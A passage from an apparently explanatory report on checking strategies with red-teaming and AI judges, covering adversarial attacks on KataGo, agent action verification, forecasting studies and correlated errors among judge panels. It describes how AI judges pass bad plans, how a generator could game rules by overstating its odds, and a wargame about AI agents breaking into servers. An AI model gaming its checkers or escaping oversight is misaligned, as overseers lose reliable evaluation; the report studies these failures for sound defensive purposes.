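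Always preparing for the most harmful reply can be too cautious, because it assumes opponents will hurt themselves to hurt the planner. It is more useful to list an opponent's plausible aims and search for the opponent's best reply under each.

Past behaviour gives only slow information about those aims. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who must learn the opponent's unknown rewards from repeated encounters. If $d$ numbers describe those rewards and the players meet $K$ times, there is a game in which any learning method can fall short of the best possible result, on average, by at least

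$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The theorem applies when $d$ is at least 32 and $K$ is at least $4d$. With 32 unknown numbers and 128 encounters, this minimum shortfall is only about 1.1 percent of the largest reward, but halving it would take 512 encounters. Few countries have fought or negotiated with the same opponent that often, and the opponent's aims may change in the meantime.

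Opponents can also act outside the model. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) chooses strategies for network attackers and defenders after simulating only part of the table of possible match-ups. It then measures exploitability against the whole table, because a strategy that no sampled reply can beat may still lose badly to an unsampled one. In a real conflict, nobody has the whole table. An enemy may bribe an official or plant false data, and a search cannot find those replies if the simulator does not include them.

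Markets are somewhat closer to Go, because profits are measurable and a rival can see prices. Timbers and colleagues note that someone could use their method to exploit a trading program, and that the program's developers could use it to find the weakness first. Suppose a fund's program sells 100,000 shares of a company at the same time every afternoon. Its past results may look good because nobody had noticed the pattern. If a rival learns to sell just beforehand and pushes the price down by five cents, the fund loses $5,000 a day. An attacker trained in a market simulator could find this reply if trades move prices in the simulator, but it would not learn to spread a false rumour about the company.

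### Red-teaming a strategy

Red-teaming means assigning people or AI systems to attack a strategy before a real opponent can. The attackers must produce a specific reply and show what happens when someone carries it out, whereas an AI criticising a plan in a debate only has to argue that the plan is weak. Before the attackers start, the checker should freeze the strategy and decide how much damage counts as a successful attack.

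The attackers should normally begin with full access, either to a written plan's text, assumptions and simulator, or to a copy of an AI system that chooses actions as events unfold, which they can query as often as they like. If they succeed, the checker can repeat the attack with only the information a real opponent would have. Testing only with restricted access is risky, because plans leak and an attack developed on one system may work on another.

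The search budget should depend on the harm a failure would cause and the resources an opponent could put into an attack. The KataGo attacks give a rough sense of scale. One percent of KataGo's training compute would have been several times what was used to find the passing trick, but far less than what was used to train the ring attacker. For a written strategy, the budget also includes people's time and the number of replies the simulator can run.

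The searchers' independence matters as much as their effort. Another copy of the generator may overlook the same reply, just as KataGo did in self-play, and the plan's author has reasons to stop looking. At least one team should have had no part in writing the plan, and the teams should use different methods and work separately until each has reported. One team might train an attacker while another asks people with experience of the real opponent to invent replies. Another option is MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) that searches for varied situations in which a player goes wrong and needs no trained attacker. Variety is useful because a trained attacker tends to settle on the first weakness it can exploit.

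If the attackers make no progress, they can first attack a weakened version of the strategy, such as one with less search or fewer reserves, and gradually restore its strength. This would give them some early successes to learn from, which the chess attacker apparently lacked.

The checker should also measure how good the attackers are. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a poker program's winnings as a share of the most that a perfect attacker could win from the same opponent. Nobody knows that maximum for a military or business plan, but the checker can plant weaknesses in copies of the plan and count how many the attackers find. If they find seven out of ten, the checker should have limited confidence in their report that the original plan has no weaknesses. The original plan's weaknesses may be harder to find than the planted ones, because the planted ones are limited to those someone could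 think of.

When an attack succeeds, someone needs to confirm that a real opponent could carry it out and that it doesn't depend on a simulator error. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' attacker won by exploiting computer scoring, which counted stones that human players would have removed first. This was a real weakness under the computer's rules, but the attack would not have won a game between people. If an attack is realistic, the planners can change the strategy, and the attackers should then train or plan again against the new version. Repeating the old attack is a useful test of the repair, but a slightly different attack might still succeed.

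If no attack succeeds, the report should say what the attackers tried and how close they came. For example, it might say: "Two independent teams each had the full plan and three weeks to attack it. They tested 400 replies in the simulator, and the most damaging lowered the plan's success rate from 80 to 71 percent. They found six of eight planted weaknesses. Neither team could tamper with the plan's data or involve a third country." The report should also show how the damage grew with effort. If the attackers were still finding more damaging replies in the last week, a longer search might have found others.

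A failure rate from repeated trials applies only to the attacker used in those trials. If an attacker loses all 50 games, we can be 95 percent confident that its true win rate is below 6 percent. The original ring attacker lost all 50 games against the defended version of KataGo, but after more training, and with a slightly different ring, it won nearly half its games.

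## Asking a second AI whether a strategy would work

Simulators, records and attacks leave some questions open. There may be no usable simulator for a new tax, or no records of an alliance that two countries have never tried. People can still do a plausibility check, which means judging, without running a strategy, whether it would be likely to work. An AI judge (an AI model used as a checker) can make many such judgements quickly, but their value depends on what someone asks it for.

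### Four kinds of answer

| What the checker asks for | A possible answer about the clinic's plan | What could show that the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Approve | The plan's failure, if someone defined failure beforehand |
| A score | 8 out of 10 | Nothing, unless the score stands for a result |
| A probability of a stated result | 70 percent chance that patients miss fewer than 12 percent of appointments in the second week | The attendance records, over many such forecasts |
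| The strongest reason for failure | If the reminders work, most of the extra patients will arrive | A test of that one claim |

A stated result names a quantity, a threshold, a date and the record that will settle the matter. One outcome can't show that a 70 percent forecast was wrong, but a series of outcomes can show how good a judge is. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it did not:

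$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a judge gives ten results a 70 percent chance each and seven occur. Its score is 0.21, even though its average probability matched the share that occurred. Another judge gives 90 percent to the seven that occur and 20 percent to the other three, and scores 0.019 because it distinguished the results that would occur from those that wouldn't. If a third judge calls all ten plans promising, nobody can score it, because a promising plan may succeed or fail.

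A yes-or-no verdict from the second AI can be scored by counting mistakes, but planners can't tell from it whether the AI thought success was barely likely or almost certain. A probability lets them set their own threshold, with a higher one where failure would do more harm.

It also helps to ask how likely the same result would be without the strategy. If the judge gives the clinic a 70 percent chance of meeting its target with the plan and 68 percent without it, the plan adds almost nothing.

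A judge's track record can still be misleading if the planners carry out only the strategies it favours. They will discover which bad strategies it approved, but not which good ones it rejected, unless they also try a few of the rejected strategies.

### Asking how a strategy could fail

A language model can produce objections to almost any plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) asked GPT-4 to argue against a business school's plan to use a billion-dollar gift to reposition itself around technology and entrepreneurship. It produced 15 objections, including that the curriculum could soon be out of date and that the school might have trouble with accreditation. The objections were reasonable, but a sound plan would attract 15 reasonable objections too, so the list is evidence about the plan only once someone has checked which objections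 are true.

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BlackSwan, a system that checks AI agents, programs that use software on someone's behalf, before they do anything that changes data, such as sending a payment. The agent's own language model first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong. Once the list is final, the model looks for evidence, using steps that change no data. If the evidence confirms even one objection, the agent withholds the action and drafts another.

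Suppose someone asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the guests. The agent can confirm the amount and the names on the invitation but still charge someone who cancelled by message. Checking whether the action is right may not reveal this mistake, whereas the objection "someone on the list may not have come" leads the agent to read the messages.

On 417 difficult tasks in a set of simulated phone and office applications, agents with BlackSwan completed 84.7 percent. Without any such check they completed 58.4 percent, and the best competing method reached 69.8 percent. Oh and colleagues also varied two parts of the procedure separately, with the model's extended reasoning switched off:

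| Question the checker asks | Possible faults written down before testing | Possible faults considered during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Do the action's requirements hold? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults made almost no difference unless the agent wrote them down before testing them. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that a model that raises and tests concerns at the same time tends to raise ones that look easy to settle. By the same reasoning, an AI judging a strategy should finish its list of objections before it sees the generator's replies or any new evidence.

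The results apply only partly to strategies, because BlackSwan defers any objection that nobody can settle without carrying out the action, and lets the action go ahead. Deferred objections in a phone application are mostly minor, such as a network failure, but in a strategy they include the ones that usually matter most, such as how the opponent will respond or whether patients will act on a reminder. A planner can use the procedure to separate objections that existing facts can settle from those that need a trial, but the deferred objections remain unanswered.

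Missing steps are also hard for the judge to catch, because it examines the actions it is given. Omitting a required change was still the agent's most common error, at about 16 per 100 tasks.

### Forecasts of treatment effects

The best evidence that AI models can predict what an intervention will do comes from economics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested whether models could forecast study results from the descriptions that researchers had registered before reporting them. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials. The models had no internet access, and their forecasts were compared with results that first appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff. There were 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested on 862 of them, from 21 papers released since May 2026.

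Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people, so errors in predicting wages, test scores and attendance can be compared on one scale. In a clinic where patients miss a fifth of their appointments, the standard deviation of attendance is 40 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 is about two points. Astra's mean error was higher, at 0.098 (about four points for the clinic), because a minority of forecasts missed by much more.

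These errors are small partly because most of the effects were small. Always forecasting no effect gave a mean squared error of 0.040, compared with 0.021 for Astra. Taking square roots, Astra's typical error was about 0.15 standard deviations, when the typical effect was 0.20. Some of that error came from chance variation in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract this variation, Astra's squared error was about 62 percent lower than that of always forecasting no effect. This shows real skill, but Astra could still easily misjudge a single strategy.

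The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and five of the six models gave ranges that contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so a wide range is a useful sign that a strategy needs a trial.

The sample favours questions that are easy to state. Vivalt's procedure drafted 14,103 questions from the registered descriptions, but most had no matching result in the papers. Studies with longer descriptions tended to get better forecasts, though those studies may have differed in other ways. It still makes sense to give a judge the strategy's full details, including who will carry it out, on whom, for how long and how they will measure the result.

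A 2026 study in *Nature*, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, found a similar ability in a much older model. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the researchers described 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants to GPT-4 and asked how people would respond. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. A model that exaggerates effects this way can pick the better of two vaccination messages and still approve a campaign that costs more than it achieves. If the exaggeration is consistent, the person using the model can measure it on past cases and correct for it. In the study, combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

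Records of similar attempts can help a judge more than extra reasoning does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had language models predict how changes to an AI system would affect its performance before anyone ran the experiment. In one setting, the rank correlation between predicted and real gains was 0.61 when the model reasoned briefly and 0.65 at maximum effort. It rose to 0.89 when the model reasoned briefly but also had the results of past experiments. Of 13 models, the worst with these records did better than the best without them. Each new experiment in this setting resembled many earlier ones, which is not true of most wars or reforms.

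### Forecasting events and forecasting actions

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. That objection does not apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems compete at the same time. AI systems took first, second and fifth place there in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

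Some ForecastBench questions include the current prediction-market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the benchmark's 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price by August. A forecaster can do well on these questions by staying close to the market's estimate, but an AI judging a general's secret plan would have no market price to use.

Judging a strategy also requires a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if someone acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in late 2026.

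A conditional forecast can be correct without showing what effect a strategy would have. Suppose clinics mostly overbook when they are already short of staff. If the checker asks a judge how long patients will wait at a clinic that overbooks, the judge may correctly predict long waits because overbooking is a sign of a staff shortage. But the clinic needs to know how much overbooking would lengthen waits with the same staff. The checker should therefore ask for forecasts with and without overbooking, and state that everything else stays the same.

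### Scores for written plans

Investors and managers who use an AI judge often ask only for a score. Csaszar and colleagues had a language model rate 138 business plans from a start-up competition on the same criteria as the investors who had judged them. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.52, so the model's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the investors' scores. The correlation was highest for the finances (0.57) and lowest for how innovative the product was (0.21). Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* that single AI evaluations of business models were often inconsistent and biased, although combined rankings came closer to those of experts.

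Both studies measured agreement with human judges, and neither shows whether the favoured businesses later succeeded. Agreement with experts is good evidence only if the experts can predict success from a written plan. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* gives reason to doubt that they can. In that study, reviewers rated AI-written research ideas above human ones on paper, but the AI ideas lost their lead once researchers had carried them out. Most correlations between an idea's ratings before and after execution were weak. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most on paper tended to excite them less after execution.

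An AI judge that perfectly reproduced the reviewers' first ratings would therefore have overrated the AI ideas too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those ideas, and current models may write better ones, or ideas that are only more persuasive.

In their other experiment, Csaszar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the problem that each of ten start-ups wanted to solve and had it write the rest of the business plan. About 250 people with investment experience rated the AI versions slightly higher than the entrepreneurs' own, even after the researchers had corrected the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar. Here too, the ratings don't show whether the AI found better strategies or made ordinary ones sound better.

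*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports a smaller test that compared research ideas people had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tried. A judge reading only the final text preferred the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting the judge search for sources did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites might have been better. But even if the judge chose the tested version in all 16 other pairs, a judge guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in six.

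### Realistic answers with wrong effects

A checker can have a model answer as each of many imagined voters or customers, first without the strategy and then with it, instead of asking it for a forecast. Even if the answers look like those of real people, the difference between the two sets may not match the strategy's real effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message.

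One study compared three small language models with two simple statistical methods trained on real answers. The language models' simulated answers were almost as realistic, with errors only 7 percent larger. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by roughly 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for the statistical methods. Across countries, the two kinds of error were only weakly correlated (0.10).

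To make the simulated answers more realistic, Li and Ji showed the models examples of how similar people had answered. The answers became more realistic, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model's estimates of environmental action, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. A different prompt, which had the models reason from a psychological theory, reduced the errors in eight of the nine combinations, even though its answers were less realistic than those produced with examples.

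The models erred partly because they overestimated how well opinions predict behaviour. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action. In one model's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, or 0.75 with the prompt that used the theory. An AI judge that made this error would overrate a strategy that changes what people think but not what they do. All three models were small and already dated, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current systems. But the reason for checking effects separately applies to any model. An error that is the same with and without the strategy cancels out when the two predictions are subtracted, while a much smaller error that differs between them does not.

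### Hiding the strategy from the judge

A judge can predict outcomes well without using the strategy. If 90 percent of a company's product launches succeed, a judge that predicts success for every launch plan will be right 90 percent of the time. A checker can test whether a judge uses the strategy by asking it to forecast the same outcome with the strategy removed.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, applied this test to drug trials with known results. Each model forecast the difference in outcome between the treated patients and the comparison group. It did so once from a description of the trial that included the drug, and once with the drug's name and description removed. The disease, the patients, the outcome measure and the type of comparison stayed in. Koyun then compared the mean squared errors (MSE):

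$$\text{Interventional skill}=1-\frac{\text{MSE with the drug shown}}{\text{MSE with the drug hidden}}$$

If showing the drug reduces the squared error from 50 to 40, the skill is 0.20. A skill of zero means that knowing the drug did not change accuracy, and a negative skill means it made the forecasts worse. The test covered 878 comparisons from 655 trials. In the table, "error removed" is relative to forecasting the same average effect every time.

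| System | Error removed, drug hidden | Error removed, drug shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulator trained on past trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |

All four systems beat the simple average when the drug was shown, but that doesn't establish that they can predict what drugs do. The simulator did better when the drug was hidden, and Sonnet 5 achieved most of its accuracy without it. The disease and the outcome measure alone provide a lot of information, such as how many patients usually improve on a placebo.

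Koyun also gave Sonnet 5 altered descriptions. When Koyun swapped the treatment and the comparison, the model's forecast switched between benefit and harm in 86 percent of cases. When Koyun replaced the real drug with an unrelated one, such as an allergy medicine in a heart trial, the model's squared error was 87 percent higher than with no drug named. These results suggest that the model uses the named drug in its forecasts.

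A score of 0.20 may understate how much Sonnet 5 knows about treatments, because the shortened descriptions still contained clues. Haiku 4.5 guessed the type of drug from them correctly 45 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance. But the score may also be too high, because all the trials fell before the end of Sonnet 5's training data and it could have remembered published results. Koyun could examine this only for Llama. On trials completed after its training data ended, Llama's skill was 0.01, but the interval ran from −0.10 to 0.12, too wide to show whether memory had raised its score.

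Sonnet 5 was also overconfident, since the ranges that should have contained 90 percent of results contained 70 percent. Vivalt's models did much better on economics, so a judge's record in one field is weak evidence about its confidence in another.

The same test works for strategies. The checker collects past cases that the judge cannot have read about, and asks it to forecast the outcome of each with the real strategy, with no strategy, and with a strategy borrowed from another case. The forecasts made with the real strategy should be clearly the most accurate. If there are no suitable past cases, the checker can at least see whether the forecast changes when the strategy does. If the judge gives a clinic a 75 percent chance of shorter waits with the booking plan, and the same chance with a plan to repaint the waiting room, its forecast is about the clinic and contains no information about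 the booking plan.

### New strategies and reacting opponents

Most trials test something that resembles earlier treatments, so a model can rely on what usually happens with similar drugs or payments. A new strategy may have no similar cases to compare it with. Predictions can also be wrong for a strategy that looks familiar, because its effect depends on what is already in place. In one of Wang, Liu and colleagues' examples, a simple statistical method predicted that a change would improve an AI system, since similar changes had helped elsewhere. The change made the system worse because the system already used the main improvement. Reminders might likewise do nothing for a clinic whose staff already phone every patient.

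Trials are also usually too small to change the conditions around them. A training course may help 200 unemployed people find work, partly by putting them ahead of other applicants. If the government trains everyone, that advantage disappears, so even a judge that forecast the trial perfectly could be wrong about the policy.

A second AI's prediction is less reliable when a strategy has opponents. Unlike patients in a drug trial, a rival or an enemy may study the plan to make it fail. An AI judge that has learned how opponents usually behave can be confidently wrong about one that has searched for the best reply. For example, the Go-playing AI KataGo often rated its position as winning until just before the ring attack succeeded.

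The checker can expose the problem by asking the judge for a separate forecast under each plausible response. Suppose the judge gives the company that plans to enter a market with low prices a 90 percent chance of a profit if the established rival matches its prices, and 5 percent if the rival sells below cost. If the rival has a 70 percent chance of matching and otherwise sells below cost, the overall chance of a profit is 64.5 percent. A single answer of "about 65 percent" would not show how much the outcome depends on the rival's choice, which is the part the judge is least able to forecast.

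### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 20 percent of the strategies that reach a judge would work. The judge passes 80 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. Out of 100 strategies, it passes 16 of the 20 that would work and 24 of the 80 that would not:

$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.3}=\frac{0.16}{0.40}=40\%$$

The judge has doubled the share of working strategies, but most of those it passes would still fail. If the generator were good enough that half its strategies would work, 73 percent of those the same judge passed would work. If only 5 percent of the generator's strategies would work, the figure would be 12 percent. Deciding how far to trust a pass therefore requires an estimate of how often such strategies work, as well as the judge's error rates.

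Reducing false passes raises the share of passed strategies that work far more than recognising more of the good strategies does. If the judge passed every working strategy but still passed 30 percent of the others, only 45 percent of the strategies it passed would work. If it still passed 80 percent of the working strategies but only 5 percent of the others, 80 percent of the strategies it passed would work.

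Few people will know these rates precisely. If the judge passes six of 20 strategies that failed in the past, the estimated rate at which it passes bad strategies is 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. In the example, that range means that between 27 and 63 percent of the strategies the judge passes would work.

A judge's rejections can be more informative than its approvals. In the example, 56 of the 60 strategies the judge rejects would have failed. BlackSwan showed the same pattern when judging the last action of a task. It rejected that action in 20.7 percent of failed tasks and only 2.9 percent of successful ones. But it raised no lasting objection to the last action in 79 percent of failed tasks, so its approval was only weak evidence of success. A planner can reasonably use such a judge to discard weak strategies or send them back for revision,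 then check the remaining ones by other means. Adding a second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

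## Reducing shared errors and noise among AI judges

The AI judge in the earlier example passed 16 of the 20 strategies that would work and 24 of the 80 that would not, so 40 percent of those it passed would work. A planner might also require approval from a second judge with the same pass rates. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, it passes 80 percent of the 16 and 30 percent of the 24. That leaves 12.8 good strategies and 7.2 bad ones, so 64 percent would work. If the second judge always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 40 percent.

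Most pairs of judges fall between independent and identical. Error correlation measures how strongly two judges tend to err on the same cases in the same direction. It is 0 for independent judges and 1 for identical ones. Suppose each judge passes 80% of working strategies and 30% of failing ones, and the correlation is $r$ within each group. Then the fraction that both judges pass is $0.8^2+r\times0.8\times0.2$ for working strategies and $0.3^2+r\times0.3\times0.7$ for failing ones.

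| Error correlation | Working strategies passed by both, of 20 | Failing strategies passed by both, of 80 | Share of passed strategies that would work |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 56% |
| 0.56 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 47% |
| 0.77 | 15.3 | 20.1 | 43% |
| 1 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 40% |

### How many judges a panel is worth

For a panel of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $r$, the effective number of judges is

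$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Averaging the panel's judgements reduces random error as much as averaging those of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would. Three judges with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and three with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. Adding judges helps less and less, because the effective number can't exceed $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.77, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. How often the panel is right also depends on how good each judge is.

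The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, in which Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Leaving out the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

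That comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so if two forecasters answer 50 percent to everything, their errors have a correlation of 1, even if they have nothing else in common. The human range also comes from other research. The models were old when the study appeared, and all three were far less accurate than the Metaculus community. Leading AI agents that can look up sources now match the market consensus, according to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026).

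*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct. For strategies, errors shared by the generator and the judge therefore matter as much as errors shared by two judges. If the generator and the judge both wrongly predict that reminders won't change attendance, the judge will approve the clinic's plan to overbook.

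Newer models share many errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two written answers in 400 cases. The judges were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In 300 other cases, their accuracy was 71 percent and the correlation was 0.60. The judges graded short texts, so the correlation for strategies could be higher or lower.

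### When a judge disagrees with itself

A judge may also give a different verdict when it sees the same case again. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change this way. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured it in a wargame, where a referee must decide what each move achieves with no correct answer to consult.

The study used 378 actions from nine games about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed fixed scripts. For each action, a player gave the chance of success and the arguments for and against it. The referee then set a difficulty and a bonus or penalty. The action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die, adjusted by the bonus or penalty, reached the difficulty. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the referee, so any change in an outcome came from the ruling.

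In one example, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the difficulty at 9 and added a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the difficulty at 12 with no bonus, and the same action failed.

The four ways of ruling come from traditional wargames:

| Method | Who decides | Outcomes changed on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Fixed rules turn the player's stated odds and arguments into a target | None |
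| Semi-rigid | An AI judge adjusts the rulebook's figure and gives its reasons | 2.9% (Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Free | An AI judge sets the figure itself | 15.9% (Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Estimative | Four AI judges from different developers rule separately, and their median estimate counts | Not measured |

The judging method affected a judge's stability more than the choice of model did. Under free rulings, replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5 percent of outcomes, but the two judges' own noise would account for about 14.7 percentage points of that. The remaining 3 points or so are uncertain because there were only nine games. Two judges who often disagree may therefore be more similar than their disagreements suggest.

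The panel of four changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. The choice of referee could therefore decide the verdict on a single strategy, even though it had little effect on the overall pass rate.

The noise also affected the exercise's conclusions. One finding, that a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. For every judge, a second run changed the number of games that supported it. Another finding depended on 190 rulings, and a second run changed the result in only one game, under one judge. Planners can count how many of a judge's rulings a conclusion depends on.

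Epstein measured how stable the rulings were but not whether they were correct. No human referees ruled on the same actions, so nobody knows which rulings were better. The second runs took place six weeks after the first, and updates to the models may have caused some of the changes.

The rigid rules, the most stable method, set the difficulty from the player's own stated odds, so an overconfident player gets an easier target. If a checker used the same rule for an AI-generated plan, the generator could improve its chances just by claiming a higher probability of success. A safer method gives the judge a starting figure that the generator doesn't control, such as the success rate of similar past plans, and lets the judge adjust it if it gives reasons.

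Asking the same judge several times reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a judge passes a certain plan 70 percent of the time. Two single verdicts will differ 42 percent of the time, while two majority verdicts from five runs each will differ only 27 percent of the time. But the majority will pass the plan 84 percent of the time, so if the plan is bad, repetition makes a false pass more likely. Reporting that the plan passed in three of five runs is more informative than reporting "approved", because it shows that the verdict was borderline.

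### Changing the models

Choosing judges from different developers, the simplest way to reduce shared errors, doesn't reliably help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 cases, each labelled by 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Having the judges reason step by step raised the overall correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

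The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8 percent. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People's errors were less alike. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the data.

The choice of developer mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Even so, the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

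It is better to choose judges by measuring their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adding five of the small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models were right only 66 percent of the time. In one set of cases, the mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different developers. In the other set, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3 percent and those three scored 68.0 percent.

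*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting study, gives some support for including a judge whose answers differ from the others'. The researchers looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions, using a scale on which always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok's forecasts resembled the others' less. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the best team using the same questions on which they scored it, and they gave no confidence intervals.

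### Changing the information or the representation

Two copies of the same model can make different errors if they are given different information. For the clinic's plan, one judge could receive the attendance records, another the staff timetable, and a third the results from other clinics that tried overbooking. An error caused by a missing fact would then affect only the judges that lacked it, though errors caused by the model's assumptions would still affect all of them.

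Discussion can remove much of this advantage. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), AI agents began with different evidence and opinions, but after they talked, the majority view matched the answer the underlying model gave on its own in about 65 to 76 percent of cases. Facts also dropped out of the discussion, which sometimes changed the final judgement. Each judge should therefore write its own report with its evidence attached, and the decision-maker should read all the reports.

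Another remedy is to state the same problem in different forms. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software specifications, which define exactly what a program should do. A model translated each plain-language task into two formal languages designed to keep it from copying the structure of one answer into the other. The system accepted a translation only if a program could prove that the two versions meant the same thing.

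When two translations were both wrong, they shared the same error less often if they were in different languages than if they were in the same language. The rate fell from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on one set of tasks and from 10.1 to 5.7 percent on another. The two-language method accepted an answer for 30 percent of the tasks in the first set, while a vote among translations into one language accepted an answer for 73 percent. Accepting fewer answers was justified, because the model's initial attempts included a correct translation for only 39 percent of those tasks. Still, only about 50 to 81 percent of the accepted translations passed the correctness tests, depending on the model and the tasks.

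Disagreement between the languages also revealed an ambiguous task, whose instructions didn't specify what the program should do with an empty word. Eight of ten translations into one language gave one answer and all ten into the other gave the opposite, so a vote in either language alone would have looked decisive.

A planner can ask for two assessments of a strategy in different forms, even though no program can prove that they mean the same thing. One judge could read the clinic's plan as prose, and another could work from an equation that multiplies bookings by the share of patients who attend. The second judge has to choose a figure for attendance after the reminders, which the first can avoid doing. Whether this reduces shared errors about strategies is untested.

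### Judging separately before discussing

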